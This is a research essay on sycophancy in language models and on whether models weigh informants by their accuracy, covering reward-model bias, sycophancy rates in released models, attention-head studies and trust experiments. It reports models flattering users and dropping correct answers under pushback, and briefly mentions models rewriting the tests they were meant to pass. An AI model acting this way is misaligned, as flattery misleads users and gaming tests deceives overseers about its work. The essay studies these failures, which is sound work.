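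Real answers vary in quality, so agreeing answers do not all earn the same reward. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a more general result. Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the rate of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left(A,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

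Training increases sycophancy if the covariance is positive, meaning that the base model's agreeing answers tend to have larger values of *e*<sup>βr</sup>, and reduces it if the covariance is negative. In the example at β = 1, dividing the covariance of 0.36 by *Z* = 1.52 gives the rise of 24 percentage points.

When training is gentle, whether a model comes to agree more or less often depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Harder training gives more weight to the best answers, which can reverse the result. In a hypothetical case, every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreement starts at 30% of answers and has the higher average reward (1 against 0.3), so gentle training (β = 0.5) raises it to 34%. Harder training (β = 2) instead lowers it to 7%, because the model learns to give the correction that scores 3.

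Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost no effect on sycophancy when the base model is already confident of the truth. This is right for gentle training. In the simple example, a model that agrees 1% of the time would agree only 2.7% of the time at β = 1. But at β = 5 it would agree 60% of the time, so unless the base model never agrees, its confidence delays sycophancy more than it prevents it.

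### Why raters might prefer agreement

The reward model gets its leaning from the raters, but only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. Comparing two answers of the same kind does not show whether agreement is better than correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, which contain one of each. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, which is zero when the odds are even, and then average the results. If this average, the mixed-pair bias statistic, is above zero, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

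This statistic can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where it is outrageous. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the statistic is slightly negative (−0.09) because the raters' strong preference against agreement in a few pairs outweighs their weak preference for it in the others. The exact rule assumes that the Bradley-Terry model can describe the raters' choices. If the model fits them badly, a small positive bias may not be enough for agreement to earn a higher reward.

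The statistic measures a preference for whatever the user thinks. It can be positive both for a user who overestimates a danger and for one who underestimates it, so including both sides of an issue in the training data won't necessarily remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters may favor answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. Raters may like an answer that is supportive or saves the user's face, even when they don't share the belief. Or they may share the belief and approve of an answer that matches it. The second reason would matter most when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, so the researchers conjecture, but did not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does.

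The accuracy of raters' approval, like that of parents' approval, is limited by what they know. A rater who knows the answer to a user's question can correct a model, as Sarah's mother corrected "farmhouse". Approval is a less reliable sign of accuracy when the rater knows no more about the question than the user does, or would rather be kind.

People seem to like being told they are right. Lee's (2026) Korean essay on AI flattery, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes an experiment that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. If developers had used that trust and eagerness as a reward, they would have rewarded the sycophancy that made participants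 less willing to resolve their quarrels.

### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how often agreement earns a higher reward in practice, Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question, such as whether muscle turns into fat if you stop exercising, and added a mistaken guess. In others, the user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and the researchers compared the average scores of the two sets.

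Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, even though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when users challenged an answer than when they offered a guess. Answers that corrected the user scored higher on the other 60% to 70% of prompts, so training on these rewards would make a model more willing to contradict the user. Human approval evidently contains a good deal of information about what is true.

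The exact figures are less certain. Shapira and colleagues got two sets of answers by telling the language model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may also have sounded warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have been scoring that tone. At least one prompt contained no false belief, because the user was guessing the model's favourite colour. Companies also often use larger reward models that outsiders cannot test.

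Shapira and colleagues next checked whether the scores predict what happens when a developer selects for reward. In best-of-*N* sampling, a model writes *N* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If a model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing answers always score higher, the best of four will agree 76% of the time, because only one of the four has to agree. If corrections always score higher, the best of four will agree less than 1% of the time.

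As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. We would expect this partly because the same reward model sorted the prompts and then chose the answers. But a different language model wrote the new answers, without instructions to agree or disagree, so the pattern was not limited to the answers Shapira and colleagues had requested.

They also compared a model before and after RLHF, and it was more sycophantic afterwards across the full set of prompts. That is surprising if correction earns more reward on most of them. In the simple example, if agreement earned one unit more on 35% of prompts and correction one unit more on the rest, average sycophancy would start at 30%, fall to 28% at β = 1 and return to 30% at β = 2. For it to rise much, the rewards for agreement must be larger than those for correction, or the model must start out more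 undecided on the prompts where agreement earns more. The share of prompts that reward agreement is therefore a poor predictor of how sycophantic a model will become.

### Sycophancy in released models

Researchers had evidence of the raters' bias before they had this explanation. Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for how truthful it was. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

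Developers have since greatly reduced sycophancy on some tests. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than its earlier Opus 4.1. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, measured how often two versions of Meta's Llama agreed with false statements about trivia. The older version agreed 39% of the time and the newer one 3.5%. Meta had built both on the same base model and changed only the training that followed.

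Other results from 2026 are much worse. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined the written reasoning of models that handle both images and text. Depending on the counting method, it found sycophancy in about 44% of cases for GPT-5.4 Mini, 40% to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 17% to 24% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was below 1% on one set of questions and above 70% on another. The developers of all three models have since released stronger ones, and these figures may not apply to the newer models.

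BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (November 2026) reported a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly talk popular models out of established facts about the climate. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes similar work from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M, where models at first rejected obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, but gave in after a few rounds of pushback. The University of Cincinnati adds that companies have made substantial changes since the study. Yet a Stanford study, described in Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, found that sycophancy was one of three known weaknesses of language models that had become worse over the years. Nearly half of the known weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described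 them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references.

These findings conflict partly because researchers use "sycophancy" to mean different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for instance, tests separately whether a model changes a factual answer under pushback, repeats the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. SycEval, which tests resistance to factual rebuttals, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while ELEPHANT, which tests protection of the user's self-image, ranked Gemini the least.

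Models seem to do particularly badly when users ask about their own lives. According to Lee's account of the *Science* study, people told users they had acted rightly 39% of the time, and eleven AI models did so an average of 49 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 online forum stories where most commenters had blamed the writer. Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions.

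The truth is harder to establish in such cases. The forum's verdict is also a count of approval, though from strangers with no reason to please the writer. Raters can look up the capital of Australia, but when they read only one side of a quarrel, they can't check the answer and have little to go on except whether it seems kind and sensible.

### Rewarding correct answers, or penalising agreement

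Developers can avoid the raters' bias by rewarding only answers that pass a software test or a proof checker, or match the known solution to a maths problem. In the earlier example, always rewarding the correct answer one unit more would reduce agreement from 30% to 14% at β = 1.

However, these rewards are narrow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways models earn rewards without doing what their developers wanted. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward for sound reasoning, a lucky guess and an invented argument that reaches the correct answer. Models that write and run code have sometimes rewritten the tests they were supposed to pass. A formal proof checker is stricter because it examines every step, but few questions people ask a chatbot have formal proofs.

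Rewards based on checked answers also can't directly teach a model how to treat mistaken users unless the training includes such users. A model could solve a million maths problems correctly without being trained on a single conversation in which a user insists on a wrong answer. It might become more confident in correct answers and therefore harder to sway, but it would never have been rewarded for correcting a user instead of agreeing.

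More ordinary feedback may not reduce sycophancy. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse a learner that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. After seeing how people react to its answers, it adopts whichever of its available theories best fits the reactions and gives the answer that theory recommends. If people approve of sycophantic answers, the learner takes the approval as evidence that those answers were good and keeps giving them. Xu and colleagues prove that, depending on the rewards, it can settle into sycophancy permanently or keep switching between sycophancy and honesty.

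They attribute such failures to the learner's faulty picture of the world, not to passing errors in human feedback. But their explanation of sycophancy also assumes that the feedback is imperfect or biased. The mathematical account by Shapira and colleagues is simpler in this respect, because sycophancy grows whenever agreement earns more reward, whether or not the model has any theory about why.

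Shapira and colleagues propose keeping human feedback but subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward for any answer that endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example where agreement earns one unit more, λ is 1 at every value of β, which exactly cancels the advantage. The model then still agrees 30% of the time, instead of 54% or 76%. The researchers prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing the increase.

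The penalty only returns the model to where it started, and 30% is still a lot. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief or an answer partly agrees. A model trained strongly for reward may find wordings that the program misses. Someone also has to know which users are mistaken, because penalising all agreement would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N* sampling by subtracting a similar signal.

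Training on preferences can also reduce sycophancy. Pandey trained two small models on 1,000 pairs of answers to trivia questions, chosen to discourage sycophancy. One model's sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% and the other's from 52% to 28%. The training method is closely related to RLHF but uses the preferences without a separate reward model. However, the person choosing the pairs already knew the correct answers.

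### Does a sycophantic model still have the right answer?

When older children praised a drawing in front of the artist, psychologists could find out what they thought by asking again in private. Researchers test models similarly by repeating a question without the user's opinion. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) keeps only facts that a model judges correctly, because a model that agrees with a falsehood on an unfamiliar subject may lack the correct information. A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital to a neutral user, but Sydney to a user who believes it's Sydney, still has the correct information.

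That doesn't show what happens inside the model when it answers "Sydney." The model might retrieve the right answer but not output it, or the user's opinion might prevent it from retrieving the right answer at all. Researchers can investigate this because they can record and alter a model's internal activity in far more detail than a four-year-old's. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and components in each layer called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones.

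Pandey studied twelve openly available models from five companies. In each, he looked for the attention heads whose activity differed most between true and false statements, and for those whose activity differed most between users with right and wrong opinions. On average, about two-thirds of the heads were in both groups. In one small model, Gemma-2-2B, switching off the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging plain statements barely changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the models detect the user's error and agree anyway.

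The experiment with Gemma is good evidence that a signal marking statements as false helps the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, but weaker evidence about the cases where the model does agree. Pandey identified the signal by averaging over users with right and wrong opinions, regardless of how the model answered, and Gemma normally avoids agreeing with a mistaken user nearly three-quarters of the time. The signal could therefore be much weaker in the cases where it agrees.

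Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied only science questions that three models answered correctly on their own but got wrong when the user named a wrong answer. In the 32-layer Llama model, the user's opinion began to affect the result at about layer 12, but the model did not settle on an answer until layer 17. Switching off the few early attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion.

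The later heads normally carry the correct answer, but when the user had stated an opinion, they carried the user's answer instead. The opinion seems to change which answer the model retrieves, rather than making it suppress a correct answer at the last moment. Mostly the same early heads were responsible when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by writing "the lightest element" instead of "hydrogen", so these heads were not just copying a word or a letter.

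A different set of heads mattered when the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an alternative. Several of them strongly encoded the correct answer just as the model was about to abandon it. Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress the correct answer. If so, the model still represents the correct answer when it changes its answer after the user only expresses doubt, but it may not retrieve the correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one.

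This is compatible with Pandey's conclusion, because a model can detect that Sydney is wrong without retrieving Canberra. But both sets of experiments used openly available models, and the ones Chen and colleagues tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may work differently.

*Not Just RLHF* (2026) put models under pressure from a jury of other agents instead of a user. It used a probe, a simple classifier that reads an answer from the model's internal activity and would be right 25% of the time by chance. When the jury consisted of named peers, the model gave in 76% of the time and the probe found the correct answer in only 19% of cases. Under the most effective kind of pressure, the model gave in almost every time and the probe was right in 0.5% of cases. At first, these results seem to show that the correct answer disappears altogether.

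But these readings come from the model's final layer, where it is about to produce its answer. In each reported condition, the probe is right about as often as the model resists, so the probe is probably detecting the answer the model is about to give. The correct answer could still be present in an earlier layer or in a form this probe cannot detect.

A model can also lean towards the user's answer by different amounts as it reasons, which a count of right and wrong answers would miss. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer. It used the models' internal activity at the end of each sentence to predict how strongly they favoured the correct answer over the user's, and these predictions explained 48% to 74% of the variation.

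The signal that Pandey found also survives training that changes the model's answers. In the older Llama, 57 of the 72 most important heads for recognising false statements were also among the most important for responding to mistaken users, compared with 51 in the newer one, which was far less sycophantic. When Pandey removed the signal, sycophancy rose by 27 percentage points in the newer model and 10.5 in the older one. Meta's later training seems to have made the model use an existing signal more. A small Qwen model that had received no training on human preferences showed some of the same overlap.

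## Do language models weigh informants by their accuracy?

Researchers can test selective trust in language models much as they do in preschoolers, by showing them which informants have been right before and then asking whom they believe. The model has this record in its prompt, so unlike a child, it doesn't have to remember who was right. Most recent models can identify which of two informants has the better record, but they differ greatly in how much they use it when deciding whom to believe.

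### Two forecasters in a river village

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, based such a test on the research with children. Six models read about Harrow, an imaginary village where Oren and Teo make weekly forecasts of the river's level. Every prompt contained a 20-week log that listed each forecast beside the outcome. One forecaster was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, no better than chance. Guan varied which forecaster was more accurate and the order of the log.

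The models then rated how likely various claims were to be true, from 0 to 100. Each claim appeared in separate prompts, endorsed by the better forecaster, the worse forecaster or nobody. Guan's main measure is how much higher a model rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did. Unlike a child in a conflicting-claims task, the model doesn't have to choose between the forecasters and can doubt both.

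When asked whom to consult, all six models chose the forecaster with the better record 96% to 100% of the time. On new river forecasts, they gave the better forecaster's word 15.5 to 41.1 points more weight. The ideal learner used earlier for the children's results would give the better forecaster a 19/22 probability of being right and the worse one 11/22, a difference of 36 points. The difference was slightly larger than this for two models and smaller for four.

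Guan also had the forecasters explain eight local events, each with a natural explanation and a spiritual one. A summer fever, for example, might come from the goat pens on the east bank or from the spirits of the burial ground. The prompts never revealed the true cause. The table shows, in points, how much more weight the model gave to the better forecaster's explanations. The last two columns come from a version in which the model played a lifelong villager in a world where spirits exist.

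| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural, spirits exist | Spiritual, spirits exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

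Five of the six models also used the forecaster's record for questions about natural causes, but gave it almost no weight for questions about spiritual ones. The sixth, Llama, hardly used the record for anything except river forecasts.

The models may have ignored the forecasters' records when rating spiritual claims because they found those claims too absurd for any endorsement to help. They rated the claims between 0 and 7 without an endorsement. In the version where spirits exist, these ratings rose to between 26 and 63, leaving plenty of room for the better forecaster's endorsement to make a difference. It did so for Qwen, but the gap between natural and spiritual causes remained in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, and to a lesser extent in DeepSeek. Guan cautions that these models may have been role-playing a villager, and all but Sonnet answered each of these prompts only once.

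Llama's caution is defensible, although Guan treats it as an outlier, because predicting a river well is weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers. The other five models may have generalized from one skill to another, much like the preschoolers who expected a strong person to be good at naming objects. DeepSeek did this most, rating real-world religious statements, such as those about God and the afterlife, 31.5 points higher when the better river forecaster endorsed them.

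How the forecaster claimed to know also affected the models' answers. In some prompts the better forecaster credited a marked post in the water, and in others a river spirit. The log was the same, but crediting the spirit reduced the weight every model gave the record on natural causes, by roughly 5 to 18 points. It added almost no weight on spiritual causes. Four-year-olds made a similar distinction when they preferred the puppet that had answered without the teddy bear's help.

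### Knowing who is better and acting on it

A model can choose the right person to consult without siding with that person in a dispute. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured the two abilities separately in 13 models. In invented scenarios, two observers disagreed about something such as an object's location. Checks had confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight.

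Zhang and colleagues had a model identify the observer with the better record in one prompt and choose which report to support in another. They then swapped the two records, changing nothing else, and measured how much the model's choices shifted. A shift of 100 percentage points means the choices always followed the record, and 0 means the swap made no difference. The last column of the table converts this shift into the share of choices that went to the observer with the better record, which is comparable to the children's scores.

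| Model | Identified the better observer | Effect of exchanging the records | Sided with the better observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 94% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 50% |

With these records, the ideal learner favours the better observer by 4 to 1, the same odds as for the two women closest in accuracy in Pasquini and colleagues' study of children. Four-year-olds sided with the more accurate woman in that pair 62% of the time. Three-year-olds, like some of these models, could say which woman was more accurate but did not follow her.

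Zhang and colleagues do not count any of these choices as mistakes, because nothing in the scenarios settled who was right and a model might have had some other reason to prefer one report. GPT-5.4, for example, was strongly influenced by whether several reports rested on separate observations or repeated a single one (70 points). This is sensible, since repeating someone else's observation adds little evidence. Qwen3.5-27B responded to the order of the reports in the text (44 points), which is much harder to justify. The quality of the current evidence had little effect on any model. Choices moved by about 15 points at most when an observer's evidence was missing part of the label identifying the object.

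Two of the Qwen models made more use of the records when the prompt restated the relevant facts. This raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points in one model and from 5 to 14 in the other. Arranging the same facts in a ledger made little further difference, but adding a general principle for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both. A smaller Qwen model hardly responded to the records under any of these conditions. The other two evidently could use the information but didn't do so unprompted. Similarly, children who were told directly that a mean speaker was competent did better than those who had to infer it.

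An informant's accuracy record is harder for a model to use when the model has to supply it from its own knowledge. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then gave them a figure attributed to one of 132 real news outlets of varying reliability. How far a model changed its answer was barely correlated with the outlet's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models were better at recognising which figures were close to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable outlets.

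The problem was partly that the models misjudged the outlets. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each outlet before answering, the models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores. But the changes in their answers correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings, so the answers often didn't reflect the ratings they had just given. Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest was GPT-5.

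Turkish past-tense endings can show how far a speaker commits to a claim, so researchers can use them to measure trust without asking about it. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) had 75 native speakers complete sentences that began with a source, such as an official text message or the lady next door. Among answers with one of the two relevant endings, 68% had the more committed one after a trustworthy source, compared with 52% after an untrustworthy one. Of ten models given a similar task, mostly small ones, two reliably shifted in the same direction as the speakers and one shifted in the opposite direction.

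Some models instead react too strongly to a partner's record. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, calculated the best decision in situations where a model works with an unreliable partner and can pay for checks or guarantees. In 36 pairs of situations that differed in the evidence about the partner, GPT-5.6 Sol always made the best decision. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 always changed their decision when they should have, but sometimes chose the wrong new one. For instance, after a partner succeeded, they chose a protective contract that would have been worth its cost only after a failure.

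### Twelve rounds with the same reporter

Giving a model a finished log tests whether it can use a record, but not whether it can build one from experience. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested the second ability with a game about two urns, one holding mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees a chip from one urn and has to judge which urn it came from. A reporter draws another chip from the same urn and announces its colour, truthfully 80% of the time. The model isn't told this figure and has to estimate the reporter's reliability.

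If a share *p* of the chips in the red urn are red and the reporter is truthful with probability *q*, the chance of hearing "red" when the urn is red is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

The first term covers a red chip reported truthfully, and the second covers a blue chip misreported as red. Suppose three-quarters of the chips in each urn are its main colour, and the two urns are equally likely at the start. If the model sees a red chip itself, the red urn is 75% likely. If the model only hears a report of red, the red urn is 65% likely when the reporter is truthful 80% of the time, and still 50% likely when the reporter is truthful half the time.

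In games with a single round, models often put the reporter's reliability at exactly 50%, which makes the report worthless. Their most common stated reason was that they had no record of the reporter, but they did this more for some people than for others. One version of GPT-5.6 Luna dismissed the report in 46% of games when the prompt described the reporter as Black and in 9% when it described them as white.

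Arnold and colleagues then had models play twelve rounds with the same reporter. They scored the model's estimates of the reporter's reliability and showed it after every round whether the report had been true. Luna's average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76. It followed Laplace's rule of succession, which the ideal learner also uses and which gives about 0.75 after eleven reports if 80% of them were true.

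The larger GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 also began by trusting almost nobody, and they and Luna ended with estimates between 0.74 and 0.80. Claude Opus 5 began with high trust, with estimates of up to 0.90, and lowered them as false reports came in, much like a child who expects people to be right. In four of the five models, the difference in estimates between Black and white reporters fell below 0.02 by the last rounds.

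The evidence affected the models' estimates more than the warning that accuracy would count. When the researchers scored Luna's estimates but never revealed the truth, the estimates stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. In nearly all versions of the single-round game, a model's final belief about the urn also matched the reliability it had just stated. This may differ from the disputes between observers because in this game the models state the reliability as a separate step and are given a formula for using it.

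### Numbers that cannot be right

A model that has no record of a source's past accuracy can still judge the source by what it says. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with fabricated statistics. Six models each read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as how many customers a company keeps. The sources were a senior manager or other authority, an outside institution, an analyst and a reference source. Each model then had to give a single estimate of its own.

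Pradhan and Goley varied how a source that disagreed with the others supported its figure. The source gave only the figure, described a sound method, or described the method and added statistics. Sometimes the statistics were impossible. In the customer example, the source reported a 95% confidence interval (the range meant to reflect the uncertainty of an estimate) only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, but a sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide.

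Shown this claim alone and asked to review it, the models identified the specific flaw in 95% to 100% of cases. In the thread, they treated the same flaw as if it were sound evidence. Pradhan and Goley measure a source's influence as

$$\frac{\hat{y}-c}{a-c}$$

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* the dissenting source's figure and *c* the average of the others. The result is 0 if the model sides entirely with the others and 1 if it sides entirely with the dissenter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the dissenter's influence was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. For GPT-5.4, it was 0.58 and 0.48. Across all models and topics, adding impossible statistics to a sound method gave the source about 74% of the extra influence that valid statistics gave it.

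The 74% only partly reflects a failure to use what the models knew, because it includes a marketing example whose flaw they rarely found even in isolation (0% to 23% of cases). The customer example is stronger evidence of that failure. The five models whose written reasoning the researchers could read questioned its impossible interval only 12% to 29% of the time, and often endorsed the source anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious and then decided to give the analyst significant weight.

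Reviewing a claim is also a different task from combining four estimates, and a model may not check statistics unless someone asks. Pradhan and Goley therefore added instructions to check them. They conclude that the instructions produced blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. In their results, however, some models lost more trust in the impossible statistics than in the valid ones. With a checklist of what to look for, the source's influence on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.48 to 0.26 when its statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid. On Opus, it fell from 0.67 to 0.28 with impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 with valid ones. The checklist is unrealistic, though, because its writer has to know the flaw in advance.

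These models were capable of what Sperber and colleagues call vigilance towards content, but they rarely used it when they had several sources to compare. They seem to have responded to text that sounded carefully analysed, much as younger preschoolers responded to a confident manner.

### An accurate source against the user or a friend

Models learn to win users' approval, so a conflict between the user and a reliable source is the closest parallel to a child's choice between a kind informant and an accurate one. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, then added a claim in favour of a wrong answer.

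The models accepted a claim more often when the prompt gave its source a higher rate of past accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. But an unsupported claim moved the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

The researchers also adapted the lamp experiment, in which preschoolers gave some answers aloud and others in private, for language models. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answer about equally in both cases, which suggests that the models were not giving the user a different answer from the one they gave in private. Approval could still have played a part, because a habit of agreeing learned in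 training could persist when the user isn't looking. Both versions also told the model that its score depended only on correctness, which may have reduced any tendency to please the user.

A model that resists the user's suggestions may resist suggestions from any source. In a further test that included both correct and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus was much less sycophantic, but it also distinguished less between the two sources. When the researchers switched off 1,000 of the parameters that supported sycophancy in two smaller models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

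Experts influence language models more than friends do. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer about a short text, the models followed them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16% when nine language models agreed on it. Friends had about as much influence as language models. The prompts called these informants experts but gave no evidence that any of them had been right before. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) found that 13 models preferred institutions such as governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

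*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gave far more weight to a person's warmth than to their competence in games about trust. Good intentions are more relevant in these games, where the model decides whether to rely on someone's goodwill, than in a dispute about facts.

None of these experiments gives a model the choice that the preschoolers faced, between an informant with a good record and one who is kind or full of praise. The users state beliefs but don't flatter, and the friends are only labelled as friends. Guan's village could be adapted to test this choice. The worse forecaster would praise the model's own work while the better one remained curt, and the researchers would compare the results with those from prompts without praise. Until someone runs a test like this, the evidence can't show whether kindness or praise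 sways models more or less than it sways three-year-olds.

### What a model reads and what it learns

In all the experiments so far, the evidence about the informants was in the prompt. A prompt affects a model's answers without changing its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. A model that identifies Oren as reliable in one conversation can't use that result in a new one unless the log is included again, whereas preschoolers still preferred the accurate woman a week later. Lasting changes come from training, and a model that weighs sources carefully in a prompt might still have learned from its training text in a way that depended little on who wrote it.

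Training can improve how a model judges informants in its prompt. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to build profiles of other AI agents from their past answers and rely on the more reliable ones. A small model that did this outperformed one about eight times its size that ignored the agents' history. The small model learned a method for judging informants, which is different from believing reliable text more during training.

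Some evidence suggests that models can learn during training which sources to believe. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained models on text in which two news sources described fictitious chatbots differently. Other descriptions in the training text had no named source but agreed more often with one of the two. The models learned to give that source's answers. The unattributed descriptions showed which source tended to be right, much as familiarisation trials do for a child.

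Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) state the idea more generally in their title, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. If this held for ordinary training, a model could discount unreliable websites without anyone labelling them.

How credible a source looks has a less consistent effect. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) compared misleading texts written as Twitter posts, blogs, news reports and research papers. The more credible the style, the less accurate the models' answers became. But *Believe It or Not* (2025), which trained models on artificial documents to implant false facts, found no strong effect from changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed. Stating the false fact directly and keeping the documents consistent with one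 another mattered more. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced the models' belief somewhat, though the rewritten documents were often also more generic.

These results are compatible if models are influenced by a text's style and by whether its source agrees with other sources, but only slightly by the eminence of the people the text names. Agreement is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because many documents can repeat the same falsehood.

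The same problem arises when training consists of feedback. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated agents, not language models, that learned from evaluators, 80% of whom were sycophantic. Ordinary agents learned to stand still because moving brought social penalties. A standard statistical method that judges evaluators by how much they agree also failed, because it treats the majority as right. An agent that checked its evaluators against fixed safety rules gave the majority's feedback little weight once that feedback broke a rule about lava, and recovered the safe behaviour.

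## Does selective trust answer the objection that feedback teaches only approval?

Selective trust helps children learn what is true, but it can't connect their first words to the world, because they can judge a speaker's accuracy only after they know some words. A model's lack of selective trust would therefore not show that its words fail to refer to anything. Whether they refer depends more on what raters know and reward, and on what it takes for a word to refer, which philosophers dispute.

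### How training could make a state about something

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first condition, while cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet both, because evolution preserved them for detecting edges.

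The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. These cells have the function of detecting real edges, so when one responds to an edge that isn't there, as in some optical illusions, it misrepresents what is in view.

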